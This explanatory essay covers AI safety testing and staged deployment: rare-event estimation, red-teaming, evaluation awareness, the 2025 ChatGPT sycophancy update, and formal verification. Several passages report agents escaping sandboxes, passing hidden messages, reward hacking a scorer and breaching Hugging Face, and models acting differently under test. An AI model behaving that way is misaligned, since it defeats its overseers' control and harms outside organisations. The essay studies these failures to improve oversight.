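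Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both kinds of method were more accurate than plain sampling. But the test was very different from an agent's real behaviour. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, unlike words in a sentence, and the event was a single output token. Wu and Hilton admit that a simple filter could block such an output, and that the dangerous behaviours are more likely to involve long texts or carrying out a plan.

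Later results on the same benchmark make importance sampling look less dependable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often found no example of the rarest events and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The original comparison partly hid this problem because it adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events.

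Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A chance of 1 in a million is the product of six successive chances of 1 in 10, each easy to estimate. They apply this to the model's internal activity, moving step by step towards the region that produces the rare output. Their estimates were less biased overall but more scattered from token to token. The older recombination method can still be the better choice if underestimating is much worse than overestimating, as it presumably is for a grid operator worried about a blackout.

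Some of this work now covers whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, sampling harmful answers from it and weighting them by how likely the original model is to produce them. For a given request, this can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas sampling the original model directly would produce an average of one harmful answer in about 10,000 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies a weakness of such methods. If the unsafe version seldom fails in the ways the original model does, the estimate can be highly unstable or collapse, even if the unsafe version often fails in other ways.

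### Searching for failures

Red-teamers and automated red-teaming programs can find in an afternoon an input that random testing would not find in a billion trials, and one such input proves that the failure is possible. Developers can then add the input to the training data, a method called adversarial training. Searching for these inputs is especially valuable against attackers. A saboteur who wants the network drawings will not choose emails at random, so it doesn't help the operator much that honest suppliers rarely use the wording that works.

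Finding a failure through a search does not show how often it will occur. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find instances too rare to arise in practice. Wu and Hilton show that, in principle, a red-teaming method can be used to estimate how often a failure will occur, through importance sampling, as long as one can calculate how much more common the method has made each input.

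A failed search is much harder to interpret. The 3/n rule does not apply because the attempts are not random draws from real use, and a thousand of them may all test the same mistaken idea. Jones and colleagues give two reasons why an optimiser misses behaviours that exist. The optimiser may search the wrong kind of input, such as the wording of an email when the weakness lies in the attachments. It may also settle on an input that works better than similar ones and never reach a better one elsewhere. Wu and Hilton add that adversarial training against one search method generally gives only weak protection against others.

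They also describe a case in which every feasible search must fail. Imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit string used in computer security. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but such inputs may well exist, and their frequency is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. If someone had built a trigger of this kind into the grid agent, they would know the input that activates it, but the red team could search for years without finding it.

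A clean result from a red team is only as informative as the team's detection probability, which is the chance that it would have found a failure if there had been one. The operator can roughly estimate this by planting a known fault in a copy of the agent and seeing whether the red team finds it, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Research on better searches continues, and AISI asks, as an open problem, whether a model itself contains enough information to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously.

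### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption may not hold if the system can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

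Given one transcript of each kind, the models scored the test transcript higher 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did better than the older ones, so later models may well do better still.

The figures depend on the method. Questions that drew out one model's ability could leave another scoring close to chance. The transcripts from real use also came from several models, and in a side experiment all the models judged those written by Claude models to be more typical of real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, so models that seem to recognise a test may partly be recognising a writing style.

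This benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considers the question on its own or acts on the answer. There is some evidence that models do both. Li and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In OpenAI's model o3, similar reasoning emerged from training intended only to improve its capabilities, so developers can make a model more alert to tests without meaning to.

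A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written output gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises tests. In other experiments in the same review, researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only that activity.

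A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully, but it may also behave badly because it knows that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

In the worst case, the grid agent could always recognise a test and would behave differently whenever it did. None of its real work would then fall within the tested conditions, so the share q in the novelty formula would be 1 and the guaranteed bound would be 100 per cent, however many trials the agent had passed. No current measurement shows perfect recognition, but a developer who wants to rely on the 3/n rule still has to show that the signs of a test do not affect the result.

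Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could instead define a probability distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a small probability, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output across that distribution. They would not need to guess which sign the model responds to. But this would require reliable estimates of extremely small probabilities for large models, which existing methods do not provide.

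### Tests that resemble real use

A more practical remedy is to build tests from real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations between people and an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the release, they graded real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

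The most useful result is that the simulation correctly predicted, 84 per cent of the time, whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, among kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts selected because they caused trouble before. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the existing tests 54 per cent, which is close to chance. Estimates of how often the model identified an exchange as a test were also much closer to those for real traffic in the simulation than in traditional evaluations.

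The forecasts of the actual rates were less impressive. Most were within a factor of two to five of the true rate, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. That assumption is hard to beat because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores the model. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, especially in the tools available to the model. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

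The main experiments covered only ordinary ChatGPT conversations, without file attachments or business customers, and graded one reply at a time. An agent that works for hours with real tools is harder to simulate, although the researchers report promising results from simulating the tools as well.

The grid operator could similarly give the agent last year's supplier messages from its archive, let it draft replies, and compare them with those the staff sent. This would cover routine correspondence well, in the proportions in which it arrives, and would give the agent few signs that it was being tested. But the suppliers wrote those messages without knowing that an AI agent would answer. Some of them, and any saboteur, might write differently if they knew.

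## Learning from limited use, and when it fails

Last year's messages cannot show how suppliers will write to an agent once they know it is one. To find out, the grid operator has to let the agent write to some of them. Developers call this approach iterative deployment. It works as a loop:

1. Release the agent for a narrow job. The operator might let it answer 50 suppliers about delivery dates, with no access to the network drawings.
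2. Watch what it does. Staff read a sample of its emails, and suppliers have a number to call if a message looks odd.
3. Find the failures and their causes. Perhaps the agent offers delivery slots that the depot cannot honour, because it reads an out-of-date calendar.
4. Correct the cause, then rerun the conversations that went wrong to check that the correction works.
5. Widen the job if the results are acceptable. If they are not, narrow it or withdraw the agent. Then go back to watching.

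The 3/n rule gives a rough idea of how fast the operator can widen the job. After n clean emails at one stage, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many emails, the expected number of failures in it is below

kn × 3/n = 3k

Because n cancels out, a tenfold expansion after a clean stage could bring up to 30 failures on average, whether the stage had 100 emails or 100,000. That is acceptable if the failures are muddled delivery dates. If even one failure would be a disaster, the loop offers little protection, because just repeating a clean stage at the same size (k = 1) could bring up to three on average.

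### What the loop needs

Six conditions have to hold for the loop to make a system safer.

Failures must be *bounded*, meaning that any harm a trial causes can be reversed. A wrong delivery date meets this condition, but emailing the drawings to a stranger does not.

Errors during limited use must be visible to someone who can act on them. For example, a supplier who receives another company's prices by mistake may not tell anyone.

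Faults must be *quick to appear*. If the operator doubles the agent's workload every month and a fault takes six months to show, the agent will be doing 64 times as much work by the time anyone learns of it.

The failures must be traceable to a cause. The agent might offer impossible time slots because its calendar is wrong or because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Correcting the calendar would fix only the first problem.

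Mistakes must be *correctable*, which includes being able to return to the earlier way of working. An operator that uses an AI system for correspondence, for example, needs staff who can still do that work themselves. A developer that publishes a model's parameters, by contrast, cannot recall the copies.

Finally, the lesson must *carry over to the next system*. Developers replace their models often, and a correction that works on one model may not work on its successor.

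If a failure could do unlimited harm, the trial itself can cause a disaster. If failures are invisible or slow to appear, the trial looks like a success and the operator expands the system's role.

### The developers' case for learning by release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, might arrive. In a discontinuous world, AI goes suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming society, and developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld its early model GPT-2. In a continuous world, each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and developers learn how to make the next one safe by using the current one. OpenAI now holds the continuous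 view, and adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, OpenAI might restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also acknowledged that the balance of benefits and harms could shift enough to change the company's plans for continuous deployment.

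According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the post subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection matters because the loop produces evidence only about dangers that have already appeared, so a company that waits for such evidence will release systems with dangers that have yet to appear.

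In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call the underlying assumption *approximate continuity*. They assume that AI's general abilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. If so, developers can test their safety methods as they go and need to prepare only for the abilities that the next few increases in scale could plausibly bring.

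The assumption is about how abilities change with these inputs, not with calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the research effort could grow very quickly. Abilities could then change enormously in a few months without violating the assumption. That would leave little time to notice and correct a failure, and Shah and colleagues expect that people would need AI help to keep up.

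Learning from limited use can still work when a model improves suddenly, provided that no single jump takes it from complete failure to reliable success, such jumps are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, and each is confined to a narrow ability. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be too poor at planning to exploit them.

The evidence for approximate continuity is fairly good for averages and weaker for single tasks. Shah and colleagues point out that large jumps have been rare in other technologies that many people were trying to improve. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Another study extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 points. On individual tasks, Shah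 and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct. In the two cases they describe, the model was trained with roughly ten times as much computation as the previous one.

Some of the apparent jumps disappear when researchers choose a smoother measure, such as how close an answer was instead of whether it was exactly right. But Shah and colleagues warn that this may be hindsight, because people often care about the abrupt measure. For example, a nearly correct program may still not run. They also raise a problem for staged release. Someone outside the company might discover a new way of prompting or equipping a model that greatly increases its abilities. If the model is already in wide use, millions of people would at once gain abilities that no safety test has covered.

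*Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary, describes the continuity assumption as "scary as all hell". Shah and colleagues concede that developers would very likely have missed some major problem if the assumption failed badly, as it would if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete.

Even if approximate continuity is true, it supports only part of the loop. It gives some reason to think that lessons will carry over, because the next system will not be vastly more able than the last. It is much less useful for predicting what a system will tend to do with its abilities. Betley and colleagues found that a modest amount of extra training on flawed code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Continuity also does not make any single failure less severe. Shah and colleagues write that developers cannot wait to observe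 severe harms in the world before deciding how to prevent them. They recommend staged deployment for ordinary mistakes, such as when an AI agent on a power grid burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

### Wentworth's argument that the loop fails where it matters

Wentworth (2022) draws a much darker conclusion from the same loop in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He argues that if people can solve AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) by trial and error, they will probably survive, because they are good at trial and error. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds in which trial and error fails, so people who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on those worlds.

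One objection is that this argument treats the loop as either working or failing, when it may work to any degree. A method of correction might fix some problems and hide others, and more research on it might be just enough to avoid a catastrophe. Defenders of the argument answer that companies already fix whatever their customers notice, so extra research of this kind matters only if the difficulty of the problem falls in a narrow middle range. The two sides disagree about how wide that range is, and nobody has a way to measure it.

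The rest of the argument depends on Wentworth's reasons for expecting the loop to break down.

**Hidden problems.** Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, and the software fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots, has the same effect. People rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This removes problems that the raters notice, but favours any that they consistently overlook. The model doesn't have to be clever or deceptive for this to happen.

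Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may not want to train a model on the verdicts of the monitors that watch it, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. This suggests a partial answer to Wentworth. People lose sight of a problem when they use the same signal to train a system and to check it, so they can reserve some signals for checking. The grid operator could train its agent on staff ratings and never on complaints from suppliers. The complaints would then remain an independent check, but only on problems that suppliers notice.

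Limited use can fail to reveal a problem when people don't know what to look for. Suppose somebody asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works perfectly and the plans spread around the world. Nobody asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and no test of the generator would have prompted them to ask. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. Engines ran more smoothly on it, but a laboratory test could not have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to appear.

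People could ask an AI system what they should worry about, but they may be unable to check the answer. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser correctly warned of an explosion and another said the procedure was a magic ritual, the lord would not know enough to tell which was right.

The developers' best reply is that many more people examine a model once it is widely used. Shah and colleagues expect users to discover abilities that the company missed. That is plausible for abilities that people want to find and can recognise at once. Wide use would not have helped much with leaded petrol, because individual drivers could not see the damage.

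**Optimising what people measure.** Wentworth quotes an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not ways to help him decide whether he *should*, because his agreement doesn't show that he has decided well. People who rely on trial and error anyway end up improving a substitute for what they care about. Police might reduce complaints instead of crime, and the grid agent could please suppliers by agreeing to whatever they ask.

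This premise is strongest where people cannot say what a good result would be. It hardly applies to the generator settings, where a computer can check each proposal against the limits.

**Sudden change.** A sudden jump in a system's abilities would leave developers no rounds of correction, so they may have to get the design right at the first attempt. Approximate continuity responds directly to this premise but doesn't fully resolve the concern. Gradual progress allows some rounds of correction, but competition may limit the number, and the problem changes as the systems become more capable. Developers could still need more rounds than they can have before a failure that nobody can undo.

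### One critical attempt, and what people can learn before it

Even if there will be only one critical attempt, people can learn useful things before it. The operator of a national grid may get only one chance to restart the whole network after a total blackout, but its engineers can rehearse on simulators and on isolated parts of the network. Similarly, AI researchers can build small models that misbehave in known ways, try to detect and correct the misbehaviour, and find out which methods fail.

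This reply has two weaknesses. Methods that work on these artificial cases may fail on a real system that misbehaves differently. Also, nothing forces a company to do this work. Engineers have to change a bad bridge design when the bridge falls down, but a company can release an AI system without having solved problems that will appear only later.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) considers how far careful iteration could go under favourable conditions. He imagines an AI system comparable to a thousand very intelligent people working together at high speed. It is roughly *corrigible*, meaning it lets people correct it and shut it down, at least in situations like those in its training. Its developers can read its written reasoning, and they have excellent security, many interpretability researchers and a wise person in charge. Harms asks whether they could gradually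 make the system corrigible in all situations.

Harms thinks that trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether failure is certain. He groups the threats into three and gives each a rough chance of bringing disaster, towards the high end of what he finds plausible: 25 per cent for jumps in ability, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

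0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent. Harms describes this as thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. With the same three estimates, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent, depending on how much the threats overlap.

The deeper disagreement is about what good behaviour shows. A reply below the essay points out that training can reward an AI system for *saying* that it has searched its own reasoning for problems, but cannot directly reward the search. Harms answers by comparing the developers to a teacher who gives a student harder and harder algebra problems, removes every opportunity to cheat and leaves the room. No single correct answer proves that the student understands algebra, but each one is evidence. A later reply objects that people who measure something easy in place of something they cannot observe usually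 misunderstand how the two are related, so the measurement can be worthless even as weak evidence.

Whether a clean record is good evidence seems to depend on the kind of behaviour. If an agent's delivery dates have been accurate so far, that is good evidence that its future dates will be too, because the operator can check each date against what the depot did. But these checks don't test how the agent would treat a saboteur, so the record is poor evidence about that.

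### The sycophantic update of April 2025

A faulty update to ChatGPT shows the loop succeeding, though later than it should have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

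OpenAI had already tried the update on a limited number of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of the company's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It decided to rely on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but caused the damage in combination. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

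This is close to Wentworth's dashboard. The training relied partly on user approval, and the small trial measured it too. Flattery tends to raise approval, so the fault could easily have looked like an improvement in the trial. A larger trial with the same measure would have led to the same wrong conclusion with more statistical confidence. The failure became clear only after full release to a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users.

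OpenAI could correct the failure because it appeared within days and the company could still go back to the earlier version. It is less clear whether the harm was limited. The effects of a weekend of flattery were surely reversible for most people, but OpenAI itself mentions risks to mental health, and a rollback cannot undo an impulsive decision that somebody has already acted on.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems, even when the metrics look good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but probably not some other fault that nobody measures. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to testers' doubts may therefore be the more useful change.

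### A limited trial inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures found in a much smaller trial, in which a limited number of staff used a model under monitoring. The model could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one case, the company had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's own instructions asked for a public submission. The model got around its sandbox restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and published the results.

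OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions over longer tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because a harmful sequence can be made up of actions that each look harmless. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

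This trial met the conditions better than the sycophantic update did, since few people were exposed and the company was watching closely. But the public submission could not be fully undone. Although OpenAI closed it quickly, other people had already used the idea in their own record-breaking entries. This did no damage, but the network drawings would have been just as hard to retrieve. OpenAI rates every action that the safeguards missed in the replay as low in severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out.

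### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its own agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been taking an internal cybersecurity test, so the harm came from a trial meant to show how dangerous the models were.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first warning signs appeared in May, when agents in training that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, and some gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company resumed the tests. By 8 July, agents had restored the message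 board and their internet access. Over the next few days, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside investigation into why the agents did this, conducted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common purpose in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but had concluded, from a published description of the test, that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI reports that its version of the scorer did not check for this, so the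 attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Almost every condition for the loop failed to some extent.

OpenAI relied on isolation to limit the effects of any failure, and the isolation did not hold. The company had also given the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not assess that claim. If it is true, this trial was less well protected than ordinary use.

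The failures were visible, but the people who needed to see them did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who responded in July did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

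The July repair also shows how a fix can correct a symptom and leave its cause in place. The security team treated the outage as a security problem and closed a route that the agents had used. The team did not change whatever made the agents look for such routes, and they found new ones within days. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, OpenAI later concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

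OpenAI has since identified four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. This suggests that a simple correction would be to give agents an acceptable way to stop when they cannot solve a task.

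The company also searched old training records with monitors it had improved after the attack. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. These findings support both sides of the argument about Wentworth's essay. The evidence was in the records, so OpenAI could have learned from it by trial and error, but it recognised the evidence's importance only after its investigators had learned from the attack what to look for.

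The outside investigation was too narrow to establish what caused the agents' behaviour. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts METR's account, says three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They therefore did not study the May and June training in which the behaviour began, or judge whether the company's remedies would work.

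It is also too early to know how well the lesson carries over. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which suggests that the company had learned to delay a model for overstepping its scope but had not yet trained the problem away.

### Learning from other people's failures

Trials also went wrong at developers other than OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. These cases make it hard to blame one company's sandbox or one unusual model, but they do not show how often agents misbehave, because a list of incidents omits the trials in which nothing went wrong.

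METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Investigators would try to find out what drove the behaviour and how training and deployment led to it. Independent researchers would do or review this work.

Such reports could be more useful to the grid operator than its own trial with 50 suppliers. Most of the emails in that trial would be about delivery dates, and the agent might never meet a task that it could not complete by permitted means. After reading a developer's incident report, the operator could create such a task deliberately. It might ask a copy of the agent, running on a system with no connection to the real network, to obtain a document that it has no permitted way to get, and see whether the copy stops.

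## How formal verification works and what a proof covers

Even if the copy of the agent stops in that trial, the operator still doesn't know what it will do in the next one. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, but which cases it covers depends on what people include in it.

### The three inputs

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers give three things to a program called a verifier:

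1. a model of the system
2. a model of its environment
3. the property that the system should have

The verifier returns yes if the system has the property in every case that the environment model allows. If it returns no, it usually gives a counterexample, a case where the system violates the property. For the voltage limiter described earlier, the system is a few lines of code, the environment can supply any number, and the property is that the output lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

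Most environments are too complicated to describe exactly, so engineers often use a *sound overapproximation*, a model that includes everything that can happen and possibly some things that cannot. For example, the grid operator may not know how quickly clouds can cut solar output in its region, but it can allow for any drop, up to a complete loss. If the property holds in all the modelled cases, it also holds in all the real ones. This approach can cause false alarms, in which the verifier rejects a safe system because of a case that could never occur.

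Seshia and colleagues note that this works well for device drivers, which interact with their environment in well-defined ways. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may not even be able to list the variables that matter, and a broad overapproximation would probably produce too many false alarms to be useful. The same difficulty arises for an agent that writes to suppliers, and would arise for the far more general systems that guaranteed safe AI is meant to cover.

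A verifier is *sound* if it never returns a yes when the property is false. It is *complete* if it always returns a yes or a no, given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which may lead the operator to reject a useful system but does not put a dangerous one into service.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes descriptions of several verifiers by their developers. The developers of PyRAT, a French tool, claim that it is both sound and complete for the most common type of network. SobolBox instead tests a network by sampling its outputs and searching for the extremes. Its developer describes its positive answers in the following year's competition as "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may miss the worst case.

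### A proof worked by hand

Suppose the operator uses a tiny neural network to decide how much spare generating capacity to keep ready. Its inputs are the current demand, x1, and the expected rise in demand, x2, both as fractions of the yearly peak. Its output is

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The engineers want to prove that f is at least 0.1 whenever x1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.3. The two ranges are the environment model, and f ≥ 0.1 is the property.

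The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The sum x1 + x2 must lie between 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The difference x1 − x2 must lie between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing. The lower bound on f is the smallest sum minus the largest difference, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The upper bound is the largest sum minus the smallest difference, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These bounds are correct, but they do not prove that f is at least 0.1.

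The true range is narrower. Since both ReLUs receive positive numbers, f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic does not find this range because it treats the two terms as unrelated. It gets its lowest value by using 0.4 for x1 in the sum and 0.6 in the difference, although x1 must be the same in both.

The engineers can reduce this error by splitting the range of x1 at 0.5 and repeating the calculation for each half:

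| | x1 from 0.4 to 0.6 | x1 from 0.4 to 0.5 | x1 from 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Bounds on f | 0 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

In both halves, f is at least 0.1. Together the halves cover the whole range, so the proof is finished.

If the engineers divide the range of x1 into pieces of width w, the lower bound is 0.2 − w. They can get arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reach it, so the method would run forever trying to prove f ≥ 0.2, even though that is true. The method is therefore sound but not complete. Better verifiers work with formulas in x1 and x2, so x1 cancels out and they get the exact answer at once. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, they enclose its output between two straight lines or treat the two cases separately. With k such ReLUs there can be 2^k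 combinations of cases, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

Now suppose a sunny spring morning arrives on which demand is 0.5 and should fall by 0.1, so that x2 = −0.1. Then

f = ReLU(0.4) − ReLU(0.6) = −0.2

The network recommends keeping a negative amount ready. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply here because the engineers included only days on which demand rises. If they had anticipated falling demand and extended the range of x2 to −0.1, the verifier could have found this failure before the network was in use.

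Seshia and colleagues suggest that a system should monitor the assumptions behind its own proof while it runs. That is easy here, because a program can check that x1 and x2 are within their ranges and, if they are not, hand over to a simpler, verified fallback controller. The researchers had managed to find monitorable assumptions only for simple cases. Writing such a check for everything that could be unusual about an email would be much harder.

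### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results for 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit, which averaged a little over two minutes in the main part of the competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that part, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Like the better verifiers described above, it carries formulas through the network and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose.

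These are some of its results:

| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Predicts optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | Limits violated by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | Rewordings stay in the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
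| Recognises photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| Recognises small images (transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |

The aircraft networks show how much verification tools have improved. When researchers first verified these networks, some problems took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

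VGG16, a test problem since 2022, is the largest network in the competition. The developers of most frontier models do not publish the models' sizes, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

Size is not the only obstacle, so a parameter count alone is a poor guide to what people can prove about a network. The transformers in the last row, which are the same type of network as language models, have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 62 per cent of their problems. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the designers of the transformer problems left out the easy ones and some of the VGG16 problems allow a change to only a single pixel.

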